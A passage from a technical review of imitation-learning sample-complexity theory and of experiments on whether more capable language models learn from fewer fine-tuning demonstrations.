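The guarantee holds except with a small probability $\delta$, and the exact version has $\log(|\Pi|/\delta)$ in place of $\log|\Pi|$. The expert doesn't have to be optimal, and the learner doesn't have to know how the environment works.

A short proof covers the simplest case, in which every candidate is deterministic. Consider a candidate that would depart from the expert at some point in a fraction $p$ of runs. The probability that $n$ demonstrations all fail to expose it is $(1-p)^n$, which is at most $e^{-pn}$. There are at most $|\Pi|$ such candidates, so the probability that any of them survives is at most $|\Pi|e^{-pn}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ gives

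$$p = \frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

So, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy that fits all the demonstrations departs from the expert in at most a fraction $p$ of runs. Even if those runs earn no reward, the policy's expected reward is at most $Hp$ below the expert's. This argument counts a loss once for each bad run, however many of its steps go wrong, whereas the older one counted a loss for each wrong step and for every step after it.

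Stochastic experts are harder to copy because one mismatch no longer rules out a candidate policy. The learner has to estimate probabilities, and telling whether an expert takes an action 50% or 51% of the time requires on the order of $1/0.01^2$, or 10,000, observations. This is why the bound contains a square root. Log loss suits this estimation because minimising it selects the policy that makes the whole set of demonstrations most probable.

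The number of candidates can also depend on $H$. A learner that can pick any of four rules at each of 50 steps has $4^{50}$, or $2^{100}$, candidates, but only four if it must use the same rule throughout. Language models are in the second, favourable case because they use the same network for every token.

### What a smaller class would save

Suppose a task has 50 steps and the developer can accept a shortfall of 1, which is 2% of the maximum reward. Ignoring constants and $\delta$, the two bounds give these numbers of demonstrations:

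| Candidate policies | Natural log of that number | Deterministic expert | Stochastic expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2^{100}$ | 69.3 | about 3,470 | about 173,000 |
| $2^{10}$ | 6.93 | about 350 | about 17,300 |

Shrinking the class from $2^{100}$ policies to $2^{10}$ cuts the number of demonstrations needed tenfold for both kinds of expert, a data-efficiency multiplier of 10. The absolute numbers are only rough because they leave out constant factors. Foster and colleagues prove a bound with a constant of 8 for deterministic experts, which raises 3,470 demonstrations to about 27,700.

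If the reward depends only on the final outcome, such as 1 for success and 0 for failure, the maximum reward is 1, which replaces the leading factor $H$ in both bounds. Limiting the shortfall to 0.02, or two percentage points of success, then takes the same 3,470 demonstrations whether the task has 50 steps or 5,000, provided the class stays the same size. Halving the acceptable shortfall doubles the number of demonstrations needed for a deterministic expert and quadruples it for a stochastic one.

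The figures for stochastic experts can be much too high when the expert's results are consistent. In their comparison of known results, Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025), *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, include a tighter bound that uses the variance of the expert's total reward. An expert who succeeds in 95% of runs has a variance of 0.0475, which reduces 17,300 to about 820, plus a term about the size of the deterministic figure. Syed and Schapire (2010), *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification*, had already proved that a near-optimal expert takes far fewer demonstrations to imitate. Both results are a reason to pay more for better demonstrators.

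Even with a very small class, the learner still needs a minimum number of demonstrations. Suppose the class has only two candidates, which differ in one situation that comes up in 4% of runs. A wrong action there loses the whole reward of 50, so choosing the wrong candidate loses 2 on average, twice what the developer can accept. If the learner starts with no reason to prefer either candidate, it has to wait for a demonstration that contains that situation, which takes 25 demonstrations on average. Foster and colleagues prove more generally that, on the hardest tasks with a deterministic expert, $n$ must be at least of the order of $H$ divided by the acceptable shortfall, or about 50 in this example. Questioning the expert, as in DAgger, doesn't lower that minimum in the worst case.

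### Whether pretraining shrinks the class

Reading the table as a comparison between an older model and a newer one is an interpretation that no theorem here establishes. Pretraining changes a network's weights, but it doesn't remove any of the policies that the network could represent. A network with a billion weights of 16 bits each has $2^{16{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings, for which the deterministic bound comes to more than 500 billion demonstrations, though robots have learnt tasks from a few dozen. Taken literally, the bound would also be higher for larger networks, because they have more settings.

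A standard refinement fits pretraining better. Before seeing any demonstrations, give each candidate $\pi$ a weight $w(\pi)$, with the weights adding up to 1. Then choose the heaviest candidate that fits all the demonstrations. The short proof above still works if each candidate gets its own share, $\delta w(\pi)$, of the permitted failure probability, and the result is

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \frac{H\,\log\!\big(1/(w(\pi^*)\,\delta)\big)}{n}$$

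If all policies have equal weight, this bound is the same as the earlier one. If pretraining raises the weight of the expert's policy from $2^{-100}$ to $2^{-10}$, the number of demonstrations needed falls as it does in the table, up to the effect of $\delta$, without removing any policy from the class.

Nobody has proved that fine-tuning a large network picks, even approximately, the heaviest policy that fits the demonstrations, so this part of the theory is still an assumption. Pretraining can also lower the weight of the policy a developer wants. For example, a company whose house style differs from nearly everything on the internet might need more demonstrations as pretraining increases.

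Li and colleagues prove a result that more cleanly separates learning what people want from learning how to do it. Their learner has expert demonstrations and can practise in the environment, but it never sees a reward. The number of demonstrations it needs depends on the number of candidate reward functions instead of the number of candidate policies. If people could want any of $2^{10}$ things but there are $2^{100}$ ways to act, the logarithm of the number of candidates is ten times smaller for reward functions than for policies. The amount of practice it needs depends on how much there is to learn about the environment. This result resembles the hope that human data will only have to tell a capable model what people want. However, the learner in the theorem gets its skill from practising the task itself, and the proof assumes that the true reward function is among the candidates.

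### A learner that asks when it is unsure

The bounds so far assume that the learner has all the demonstrations before it starts. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) studies a learner that acts in a world that never resets and can hand any decision back to the demonstrator. The learner keeps a list of candidate models of the demonstrator and updates their weights by Bayes' rule each time the demonstrator acts.

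At each step the learner considers only the candidates with the most weight. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of them gives it, and asks the demonstrator the rest of the time, so it asks more often the more these candidates disagree. Suppose there are two such candidates. One gives actions A and B probabilities of 70% and 30%, and the other gives them 50% each. The learner then does A with probability 50%, does B with probability 30%, and asks the demonstrator the remaining 20% of the time.

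Write $\theta_t$ for the probability of asking at step $t$, $|\mathcal{A}|$ for the number of possible actions, $w$ for the prior weight of the true demonstrator, and $\alpha$ for a setting that determines how light a candidate can be before the learner ignores it. Cohen and colleagues prove that

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\theta_t^{\,3}\Big] \;\le\; |\mathcal{A}|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right)$$

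The true demonstrator, which has prior weight $w$, stays among the candidates with probability at least $1-\alpha/w$, so $\alpha$ has to be well below $w$. If $\alpha$ is a fixed fraction of $w$, the bound grows roughly as $1/w^4$, and doubling $w$ cuts it by a factor of 16. Requests for demonstrations become rarer over time but need not stop. A learner that asked with probability $1/\sqrt{t}$ at step $t$ would satisfy a bound of this kind while making about 200 requests in 10,000 steps and 2,000 in a million.

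The bound is extremely loose. In a toy example, the learner recommends restaurants to three fussy clients of a travel agency and starts with 531,441 candidate models. Each run had 32,768 steps, about 12,300 of which called for a recommendation. Over 20 runs, the learner asked for help about 487 times per run on average, and no client left. If the candidates start with equal weights, the right-hand side of the inequality is about $2\times10^{50}$.

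Cohen and colleagues argue informally that early demonstrations can raise $w$ quickly. If half the candidates confidently predict one action and the rest another, a single observation nearly doubles the true demonstrator's weight. A pretrained model might also start with a large $w$. This is the same interpretation as before, and it again assumes that the true demonstrator is among the candidates, which Cohen and colleagues call infeasible in many realistic settings.

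### Continuous actions

The proof based on whole runs does not help when actions are continuous, as they are for many robots. If the expert turns a joint by 10 degrees and the policy turns it by 10.001, they have taken different actions. The policy then departs from the expert in practically every run, so $p$ is 1 and the bound is useless.

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) constructs tasks on which any smooth, deterministic imitator makes errors in operation that are exponentially larger, in $H$, than its errors on the expert's demonstrations. This happens even though disturbances in these tasks die away exponentially and the expert's actions vary smoothly with the situation. The proof uses two possible worlds, each with an expert whose policy is stable in that world but unstable in the other. The learner can't tell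 from the demonstrations which world it is in. Doing nothing would be safe in both worlds, but it wouldn't imitate the expert.

An error that grows by 10% per step grows about 117-fold over 50 steps. Compensating for that growth takes about 117 times as many demonstrations if the error on recordings falls in proportion to $1/n$, and almost 14,000 times as many if it falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

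Developers can avoid some of this by changing the policy or the data. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that *action chunking* prevents the exponential growth when the system is stable without any control. A chunking policy commits to several actions before using a new observation, as many robot policies do. For systems without this stability, the paper proves that adding random noise to the expert's actions during some of the recordings is enough. The expert then has to correct small deviations, so the recordings include examples of how to recover. Unlike DAgger, this method doesn't require going back to the expert repeatedly.

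Cao and Xie analyse a different remedy, rounding each action to one of a finite set. If the dynamics are stable and the policy is suitably smooth, behaviour cloning then achieves the error rates Foster and colleagues proved, plus a rounding error that more demonstrations don't remove.

When the system may be unstable, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that no method using only ordinary expert recordings can avoid exponential growth in error on their hardest tasks. A smaller policy class wouldn't help by itself. Knowledge of the dynamics could, because the proofs depend on the learner not knowing them, and they note that some methods use this knowledge to avoid the exponential growth, though these may be very slow. A robot model that had learnt enough physics in pretraining might therefore avoid it too, but only if it had learnt the physics of that particular task.

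### Experts who make slips

Human demonstrators make mistakes. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) model an expert who at each step follows the right policy with probability $1-\eta$ and otherwise draws an action from a noise distribution. The learner's goal is to do as well as the expert would without these mistakes.

For a learner that has only recordings, the number of demonstrations rises by a factor of about $(1-\eta)^{-(H+2)}$, which is exponential in the length of the task. A demonstration of 50 steps contains no slip with probability $(1-\eta)^{50}$, so clean examples of the late steps become very rare. If the learner instead acts for itself and asks the same unreliable expert about each situation it reaches, every answer has the same chance of being right, however late in the task it comes. With a deterministic underlying policy, and slips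 spread thinly over many wrong actions, the factor is only about $1/(1-\eta)^2$. For 50 steps, ignoring constants:

| Slip rate per step | Demonstrations with no slip | Extra demonstrations, recordings only | Extra rounds, asking about the learner's own situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 61% | 1.7 times | 1.02 times |
| 5% | 8% | 14 times | 1.1 times |
| 20% | 1 in 70,000 | 110,000 times | 1.6 times |

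(In one round, the expert answers for all 50 steps of one run.)

A slip rate of 5% would more than cancel the tenfold saving from the smaller policy class. Sriraman and colleagues prove that the exponential growth is unavoidable on some tasks even when the learner knows the exact rate and pattern of the noise. Their lower bound describes the worst case. A slip that the expert notices and corrects is less of a problem than one that ruins the rest of the run.

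In one of their experiments, a small language model learnt to add 31 numbers modulo 7 by writing out the intermediate steps. With a clean expert, behaviour cloning learnt fastest. With an expert that had a 20% chance of going wrong at each token, and produced only noise after its first error, behaviour cloning learnt nothing, even after more than a million interactions. The version of on-policy training that their theory suggests reached perfect accuracy. It also made some progress on school mathematics problems with an expert so noisy that it never got an answer right. In both experiments the expert was another model, which, unlike a person, can feasibly answer a million questions.

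### Experts outside the class

All the bounds for $\Pi$ assume that some candidate matches the expert. Bagnell says this assumption is generally far too strict. A robot may have two cameras, while its demonstrator had eyes, hands and years of experience, and a model that reads a doctor's notes hasn't seen the patient.

When the expert is outside the class, the natural goal is to do nearly as well as the best candidate in it. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi and Block, 2025) proves that ordinary next-token prediction may miss that goal by a factor that grows with $H$. A more robust version reduces the factor to roughly $H$, and no objective of the same general type can do better in the worst case. The data contain enough information to keep the factor constant, but Rohatgi and Block find a trade-off between lowering the factor and limiting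 computation.

Foster and colleagues find no worst-case advantage in questioning the expert, but their result requires a clean expert whose policy is in the class the learner can represent. The racing game, where DAgger helped a lot, may not have met that condition, because the learner's policy was a simple linear function of the screen image. A larger network might have come closer to the driver's policy, but no network can recover information that the demonstrator used and the recording lacks.

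### From bounds to real models

An upper bound is a number of demonstrations that is enough even in the worst case. If one model's bound is 3,470 demonstrations and another's is 350, the first model may still need only 200 on a real task. Comparing upper bounds can therefore show how better models might need fewer demonstrations, but it can't establish that they do. A lower bound shows that fewer demonstrations than some number won't be enough, but most known lower bounds come from tasks that theorists designed to be hard.

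None of these theorems takes a model's size, pretraining or benchmark score as an input. To use the weighted bound to forecast how many demonstrations a model needs, someone would have to measure the prior weight a pretrained network gives to a particular expert's policy, and Cohen and colleagues say they can offer no general guidance on estimating it. Experiments are therefore needed to determine how that weight changes as models become more capable.

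The theorems also measure how far the learner falls short of the expert, not how well it does the task. Random slips aside, a learner that exactly copies a mistaken expert has a shortfall of zero, so the theory addresses the scarcity problem but not the oversight problem.

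## Experiments on whether larger language models need fewer examples

Researchers can't yet measure how much weight a pretrained network gives to the right policy, but they can train models of different sizes on the same examples and compare the results. The larger model usually does better, so it needs fewer examples to reach a given score. There is much less evidence that each added example improves a larger model more than a smaller one. Most of these experiments use size as a proxy for capability, and many measure how well a model predicts text rather than how well it performs a task.

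### Examples in the prompt

Brown and colleagues averaged scores over 42 benchmarks for models of increasing size, up to GPT-3. Accuracy without examples rose steadily with size, and accuracy with examples in the prompt rose faster, so larger models gained more from the examples. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, GPT-3 scored 81.5 with no examples, 84.0 with one and 85.0 with several, so most of the gain came from the first example.

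Brown and colleagues concluded that larger models are better at in-context learning. That may be right, but examples also show a model what form the answers should take. A larger model that has already learned more of the answers in training would gain more from seeing that form, even if it learned nothing else about the task from the examples.

### Pretraining measured as extra data

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, found a way to express the benefit of pretraining in units of data. They trained networks to predict code in the programming language Python. Some networks started from scratch, some had first trained on English text, and some had first trained on an equal mix of text and code in other languages. For each pretrained network, the researchers worked out how much more Python a network of the same size would have needed to predict equally well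 from scratch. They called this extra amount the *effective data transferred*, $D_T$. When Python is scarce, it roughly follows

$$D_T = k\,D_F^{\,\alpha}\,N^{\beta}$$

where $D_F$ is the number of characters of Python used in fine-tuning and $N$ is the number of parameters. For networks pretrained on text, $k$ is 19,000, $\alpha$ is 0.18 and $\beta$ is 0.38.

Take a network with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, which is about 7,500 lines of code at 40 characters a line. Then $D_F^{\,\alpha}$ is about 9.7 and $N^{\beta}$ about 774, so $D_T$ is about 142 million characters. Pretraining on English was worth roughly 475 times as much Python as the network saw in fine-tuning. (Hernandez and colleagues put the figure for this same case at about 1,000 when they read it off their measured curves, so the formula can be wrong by a factor of two.)

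A network ten times larger has $10^{0.38}$, or 2.4, times as much effective data. The smaller network would need $10^{0.38/0.18}$, or about 130, times as much Python to get the same increase. Hernandez and colleagues treat $\beta$ as twice $\alpha$, which gives about 100 instead. This result is the strongest evidence from these experiments that larger models need fewer examples.

This saving depended on pretraining as well as size. When there was little Python code to train on, pretrained networks kept improving as they grew, while networks trained from scratch stopped improving.

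The kind of pretraining mattered too. Hernandez and colleagues extrapolated their formula to a model of GPT-3's size that had seen almost no Python. They estimated that pretraining on text alone was worth about 370 million characters of Python, and pretraining on a mix of text and code about 4.1 billion. A further 300 characters of Python would multiply the first figure by 2.8 and the second by 1.7, so the model with more relevant pretraining would benefit proportionally less from the same examples. The researchers call this calculation speculative because it assumes a model about 100 times larger than any they tested, and about 100,000 times less data.

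The experiments covered only one target language, Python, and measured only prediction error. The researchers also hadn't tuned their training settings for small datasets, the case most relevant to learning from scarce human data. When Python data was abundant, small pretrained networks ended up worse than networks trained from scratch, an effect Hernandez and colleagues call *ossification*. This is a reason for caution in extending the formula to large datasets, but it isn't a problem for someone with 50 examples.

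### Whether size could replace examples entirely

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, fine-tuned models of 1 to 16 billion parameters to translate and summarise. They found that prediction error $L$ approximately followed

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}D^{\beta}} + E$$

where $N$ is the model's size, $D$ the number of fine-tuning examples and $E$ the error that neither can remove. The exponents are new ones, fitted to these tasks. Because $\beta$ is the same for every size, doubling the examples removes the same fraction of the removable error from a small model as from a large one.

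The formula also gives a data-efficiency multiplier. Two models have the same error when $N^{\alpha}D^{\beta}$ is the same for both, so a model $r$ times larger needs $r^{\alpha/\beta}$ times fewer examples. When Zhang and colleagues trained only a small set of added parameters and froze the rest of the network, $\alpha$ was clearly larger than $\beta$, so doubling the model's size more than halved the number of examples it needed. Training the whole network usually gave a much higher $\beta$, which means that, other things being equal, increasing the model's size saves fewer examples.

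If this formula held for all sizes, a large enough model would need almost no examples. Zhang and colleagues also tried a second formula, commonly used for models trained from scratch, in which even an infinitely large model needs some minimum number of examples. They fitted both formulas to English–German translation and tested them on held-out runs. When model size varied, the first formula had an average error of 0.0048 and the second 0.0079. But for LoRA, a common method that trains small add-on modules, the second was slightly better (0.0045 against 0.0047). When the amount of pretraining data varied, the two formulas had practically equal average errors.

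That is weak evidence about whether a minimum exists. The researchers had only four model sizes to fit, and some predictions for the fifth, 16 billion parameters, were far off, partly because one of the models of that size had trained unstably. The smallest training set had 8,000 examples, so these experiments couldn't have detected a minimum of a few dozen or a few hundred.

More pretraining on the same kind of text may have a limit of its own. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) fits a formula to a model with 2.8 billion parameters:

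$$L = \left(A\,p^{-\alpha} + G\right)f^{-\beta} + E$$

where $p$ is the amount of pretraining and $f$ the amount of fine-tuning data. The constant $G$ is the *transfer gap*, the part of the difficulty that remains after unlimited pretraining. If $G$ is above zero, reaching an error of $L^*$ takes at least $(G/(L^*-E))^{1/\beta}$ units of fine-tuning data, however long the pretraining was. The paper concedes that a different formula may well predict better. The idea is plausible, though. Reading more novels would presumably teach a model less and less about a company's filing system.

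Zhang and colleagues found that increasing a model's size usually helped more than increasing its pretraining data. But they varied the pretraining data only for their smallest model and used snapshots from partway through pretraining, which they acknowledge is not ideal. They also suspect that broader pretraining matters more for creative work than for translation.

These formulas can make small differences between models look very large. Li, Liu and Xing (2025), in *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, combined the effective-data idea with Zhang and colleagues' law to choose a mixture of training data. For a model with 3 billion parameters, they estimated $\beta$ at 0.051 for following instructions and 0.043 for mathematics. With exponents this low, tripling the effective data removes only about 5% of the removable error. A second model with 10%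 less removable error on the instruction data would count as eight times more sample-efficient, because the first model would need eight times the data to catch up. The exponents are rough estimates, since Li and colleagues fitted five constants for each kind of data to just five training runs, but any nearly flat learning curve exaggerates small differences in this way.

### Tripling the examples at three model sizes

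In a 2026 comparison, O'Neill and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models, with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, on tasks from two of their customers, using one dataset about leasing and another about security. They trained each model with LoRA on 5,000, 10,000 or 15,000 examples, using each example once and keeping the same settings throughout. They then measured validation loss, the prediction error on examples kept out of training.

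Going from 5,000 to 15,000 examples lowered the loss by about 20% on the leasing data and about 8% on the security data. The percentages were nearly the same for all three models. The larger models had a lower loss throughout, but they did not gain more from the extra examples. Their loss fell slightly less in absolute terms because it was lower to begin with.

O'Neill and colleagues don't convert the larger model's lead into a number of examples, but the slopes of the curves make it possible to estimate one. Suppose a larger model's loss is 5% lower after 5,000 examples. If each curve is a simple power law, the smaller model would need about 6,400 examples to match it on the leasing data and about 9,800 on the security data, or roughly 1.3 and 2 times as many. Both multipliers are far below the hundredfold saving in the Python experiments, although those involved a tenfold increase in model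 size and a different kind of task.

O'Neill and colleagues call this a local check, not a full scaling law. In separate runs over a wider range, with 5,000 examples, loss fell on all four datasets as Qwen3 models grew from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The fitted curves level off, so at some point making the model larger would stop helping. For the leasing data, the estimated limit is a loss of 0.31, with a 95% interval from 0.12 to 0.37. The limit could reflect a shortage of examples or the fact that some of the text is unpredictable.

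The researchers work for Baseten, a company that sells services for running and training AI models, so they have a commercial interest in the value of fine-tuning. The finding about size doesn't obviously favour the company, but nobody outside it can check the results on the anonymised customer data. Three other features limit what the result implies about scarce human demonstrations:

- **The amount of data.** Thousands of examples are not a few. At seven hours each, the average for the tasks in GDPval, 5,000 demonstrations would take 35,000 hours. A larger model's advantage might be greatest in the first 50 examples, which this experiment didn't isolate. (Studies of small, carefully curated datasets come closer to that case.)
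- **The source of the data.** A model drafted each answer, an automated evaluator explained what was wrong with it, and the model revised it until it passed. No person wrote any of the answers. Human examples would probably be less consistent.
- **The measure.** A lower loss doesn't always mean better work. On the leasing task the untrained models already scored well with the evaluator, and fine-tuning barely improved that score. Yet this was the dataset where extra examples reduced the loss most.

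O'Neill and colleagues found that lower loss usually went with work that was judged better when the model, task and training method stayed the same. The relationship did not hold between model families. On some tasks, Llama models predicted the text better than Qwen models of similar size but did the work worse. Loss is therefore a reasonable way to compare the three Qwen models but a poor way to compare models from different developers.

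In these experiments, training on each example many times did not make up well for having few examples. Loss reached its lowest point after about two passes through 5,000 examples and then rose. It rose faster for a 1.7-billion-parameter model than for 8-billion-parameter models, which suggests that the smaller model ran out of useful things to learn from the data sooner. Replacing repeated examples with new ones, while keeping the total amount of training the same, lowered the loss in all 12 comparisons between 5,000 and 10,000 examples, by 16% on average.

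Repetition also damaged other abilities. A fully fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.73 on a general test of following instructions after two passes through a customer-support dataset, but 0.34 after eight passes.

### Why tasks differ so much

Je and Raffel started with smaller training sets, from 50 examples to 5,000, and measured accuracy instead of loss. They mainly used one model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, on 30 tasks. The median accuracy was 49% without training, 67% after 50 examples, 82% after 500 and 94% after 5,000. Tasks on which the model started equally badly could still need very different amounts of data:

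| Task | Accuracy before training | Best accuracy after training | Data efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working out when events happened | 25% | 100% | 0.77 |
| Counting objects in a sentence | 25% | 97% | 0.52 |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects | 25% | 65% | 0.38 |
| Tracking objects as people swap them | 20% | 95% | 0.26 |
| Spotting when a court overrules a decision | 82% | 97% | 0.52 |
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 85% | 90% | 0.17 |

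Data efficiency is Je and Raffel's average of rescaled performance, so a higher value means that the model needed fewer examples. (They put the number of examples on a logarithmic scale here, so that the difference between 50 and 100 counts as much as the difference between 2,500 and 5,000.)

Across the 30 tasks, the correlation between starting accuracy and data efficiency was only −0.31, which is weak enough to be chance. This gives little support for predicting data needs from a model's zero-shot score. It doesn't refute the argument that better models need fewer examples, because it compares one model's results across tasks rather than different models on the same task. The measure is also biased against tasks with high starting accuracy. On the yes-or-no questions, for example, the model could gain only five more percentage points, probably on the hardest cases.

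A better predictor of data efficiency was how similarly different examples would change the model's weights. Je and Raffel calculated the change that training on each of 32 labelled examples would cause, using examples the model was unsure about. If the changes point in similar directions, learning from one example also helps with the others. Otherwise, the model may have to learn many things separately. The similarity of the changes had a correlation of 0.68 with data efficiency.

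This suggests why a more capable model might need fewer examples for one task but not for another. A model that can already count may only have to learn that a question requires counting, which it can learn from almost any example. On an exam that covers 57 subjects, an example about algebra won't supply a missing fact about law. Accuracy on that exam stayed below 75% of the human level even with 10,000 examples.

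Je and Raffel repeated the experiments with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and their predictor was again the best of those they tried. These runs don't isolate the effect of capability, because the models come from different developers and differ in much more than size.

A model sometimes fails to learn even the examples it trained on. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn*, turned training examples from ten datasets into multiple-choice questions and gave them to models that had finished training on those datasets. On average, the models consistently got about 15% of the questions wrong. The researchers attribute these failures to several causes, including contradictory examples, too little training on rare patterns, and examples that depend on knowledge the original model lacked.

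When that is the cause, a better pretrained model would gain more from the same demonstration because it could understand it. But it would gain less if it already knew what the demonstration teaches. So there may be no general answer to whether examples help better models more.

### Hundreds of demonstrations in a prompt

Most of the tasks so far require a single answer. In *LMAct* (Ruoss, Pardo and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024), language models had to choose one action after another, as robots do. The prompt contained up to 512 complete expert demonstrations, which could run to a million tokens, but didn't explain the rules. The model then had to play chess, noughts and crosses or an Atari game, solve a crossword, cross a grid or make a simulated cheetah run.

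All eight models date from 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to what 2026 models can do. More demonstrations usually made little difference. In chess, the models lost almost every game to a deliberately weakened program, however many expert games they had seen. OpenAI's o1 and o1-preview solved most of the crosswords, and the number of demonstrations hardly mattered.

There were exceptions, where more demonstrations either helped or hurt. On noughts and crosses, o1-mini and o1-preview improved steadily and matched the expert after 256 demonstrations. With more demonstrations, Google's Gemini models got better at crossing the grid when the prompt gave positions as coordinates, but most models got worse when it showed the grid as text characters. On the cheetah task, one demonstration helped nearly every model, but more than two made the results worse.

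When Ruoss and colleagues tested the models on the exact episode in the prompt, all except o1-mini copied the expert's actions well, so they could read the demonstrations. The models struggled to apply the demonstrations to a new situation. The researchers couldn't tell whether the models had failed to infer the task or had trouble using so much text at once.

A model whose learning curve is flat when demonstrations are in its prompt might still learn from the same demonstrations through fine-tuning, which LMAct didn't test. The researchers released the benchmark, so others can run it on newer models. A useful comparison would record each model's whole learning curve, because a newer model might score far higher with no demonstrations and still gain nothing from the first hundred.

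### Which meaning of "more sample-efficient" the results support

The table sorts the results by the three claims. "Implied" means the result follows from a fitted formula or the position of the curves, rather than from a direct count of the examples each model needed.

| Experiment | Higher score from the same examples | Fewer examples for the same score | Larger gain from added examples |
|---|---|---|---|
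| Brown and colleagues | Yes | Not shown by the average | Yes, in accuracy |
| Hernandez and colleagues | Yes | Yes, about 100 times fewer for 10 times the size | No, the same factor at every size |
| Zhang and colleagues | Yes | Implied | No, the same share of removable error |
| *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* | Yes, with more pretraining | Implied, down to a minimum | No, the same share of removable error |
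| O'Neill and colleagues | Yes | Implied, by an unstated amount | No, the same percentage |
| Ruoss and colleagues | On some tasks | No clear pattern | No clear pattern |

The fitting exercise by Li and colleagues, the main results of Je and Raffel, and the 15% of unlearned examples don't belong under any of the three claims, because they don't test whether a more capable model learns from fewer examples.

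The finding that larger versions of GPT-3 gained more from examples may not conflict with the other results. Brown and colleagues compared no examples with a few dozen in a prompt, while O'Neill and colleagues compared 5,000 with 15,000 training examples. A larger model could make better use of the first few examples and then improve at the same rate as a smaller one. The studies also used different measures, loss and accuracy, and an equal percentage reduction in loss can produce unequal changes in accuracy.

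The middle column matters most to a developer with little expert time available. In all the results there that come from varying a model's size, larger models need fewer examples, but how many fewer is very uncertain, and the hundredfold figure comes from predicting Python code, not from imitating an expert at work. Mallen and Belrose's comparison of three models is closer to a situation where expert labels are scarce. If larger models need fewer good examples to learn a task, they may also need fewer harmful ones to learn bad behaviour, so each mistake in a small dataset would do more damage.

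## Experiments with methods that learn more from each demonstration

The language-model experiments above mostly kept the training method fixed and changed the model or the data. A developer who is short of expert time can also change the method to try to get more from each demonstration. They can pick the demonstrations very carefully, let the model practise and use the demonstration to correct its attempts, or work out what the expert was trying to achieve and train the model to achieve it. All three approaches rely on abilities the model already has, so they might work better as models improve.

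### Choosing a few good examples

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA on 1,000 prompts and answers. Most came from forums and how-to sites, and the researchers wrote many of the others. Human judges rated the model's answers as good as GPT-4's, or better, in 43% of comparisons. The researchers concluded that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mostly teaches it which style and format to use. In a follow-up, they added 30 example conversations, and the share of excellent replies in conversation rose from 45% to 76%. The model could probably already do most of what conversation requires, since 30 examples seem too few to teach it.

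In 2025 three research groups tried the same idea on harder tasks, in the papers *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues), *LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues) and *LIMI* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues).

| Dataset | Examples | Starting model | Test | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | 1,000 | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | AIME 2024 | 26.7% | 50.0% |
| LIMO | 817 | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | AIME 2024 | 16.5% | 57.1% |
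| LIMI | 78 | GLM-4.5, 355 billion parameters | AgencyBench | 45.1% | 73.5% |

AIME is an American school mathematics competition. AgencyBench, from the same research group as LIMI, tests AI agents on long software and research tasks. A comparison model trained on 10,000 examples from another dataset scored only about 48% on AgencyBench.

The s1 team had 59,000 questions with worked reasoning and selected 1,000 that were hard, varied and well presented. A model trained on those 1,000 solved 15 of the 30 problems on AIME, a math competition, compared with 16 after training on all 59,000 and 11 after training on 1,000 chosen at random. Careful selection apparently recovered nearly all the benefit of the full set, though it beat random selection by only four problems.

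*One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a critical review of a related training method, gives several reasons to distrust small differences on this test. Sampling the same model's answers twice can change its score by as much as 15 points. Some of the 2024 problems were in models' pretraining data. Qwen models can also improve on such tests when the training signal is random, though two other model families do not. Scores in the table vary too, with the same Qwen model starting at 26.7% in one row and 16.5% in the other.

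The small counts also don't reflect the full cost of the data. s1 selected its 1,000 examples from 59,000, with reasoning written by another AI model, and LIMO also drew on AI-written solutions. Someone who has to pay an expert for each worked solution can't afford to collect that many and discard most of them.

### Teaching a skill or bringing one out

LIMO most directly tests whether a more capable model gains more from the same demonstrations. It compares two Qwen models of the same size, fine-tuned on the same examples. The older model, which had weaker pretraining, scored about 10% on AIME after fine-tuning, while the newer one scored 57.1%. The older model therefore gained at most about 10 points, compared with about 40 for the newer one. Better pretraining greatly increased the gain from a fixed set of demonstrations, because the examples were useful mainly to a model that already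 knew the mathematics.

The s1 paper found another sign that the model already had the skill. When the fine-tuned model was about to stop reasoning, inserting the word "Wait" made it continue, which raised its AIME score from 50% to 57% without further training.

Examples can also teach a model facts that were not in its pretraining data. In *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, An and colleagues (2026) trained three models on questions about news from after the models' pretraining had ended. The models answered at most 1.5% of the test questions correctly beforehand and between 35% and 48% after ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Learning facts of this kind probably requires a minimum number of examples, because a model can infer little about one news story from another.

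Some skills fall between these cases because the model has them but rarely uses them successfully. A sensible check is to let the starting model attempt each problem many times. If one attempt in fifty succeeds, fine-tuning may only have to make success more frequent, but if none of a thousand succeeds, the examples probably have to teach the model something new.

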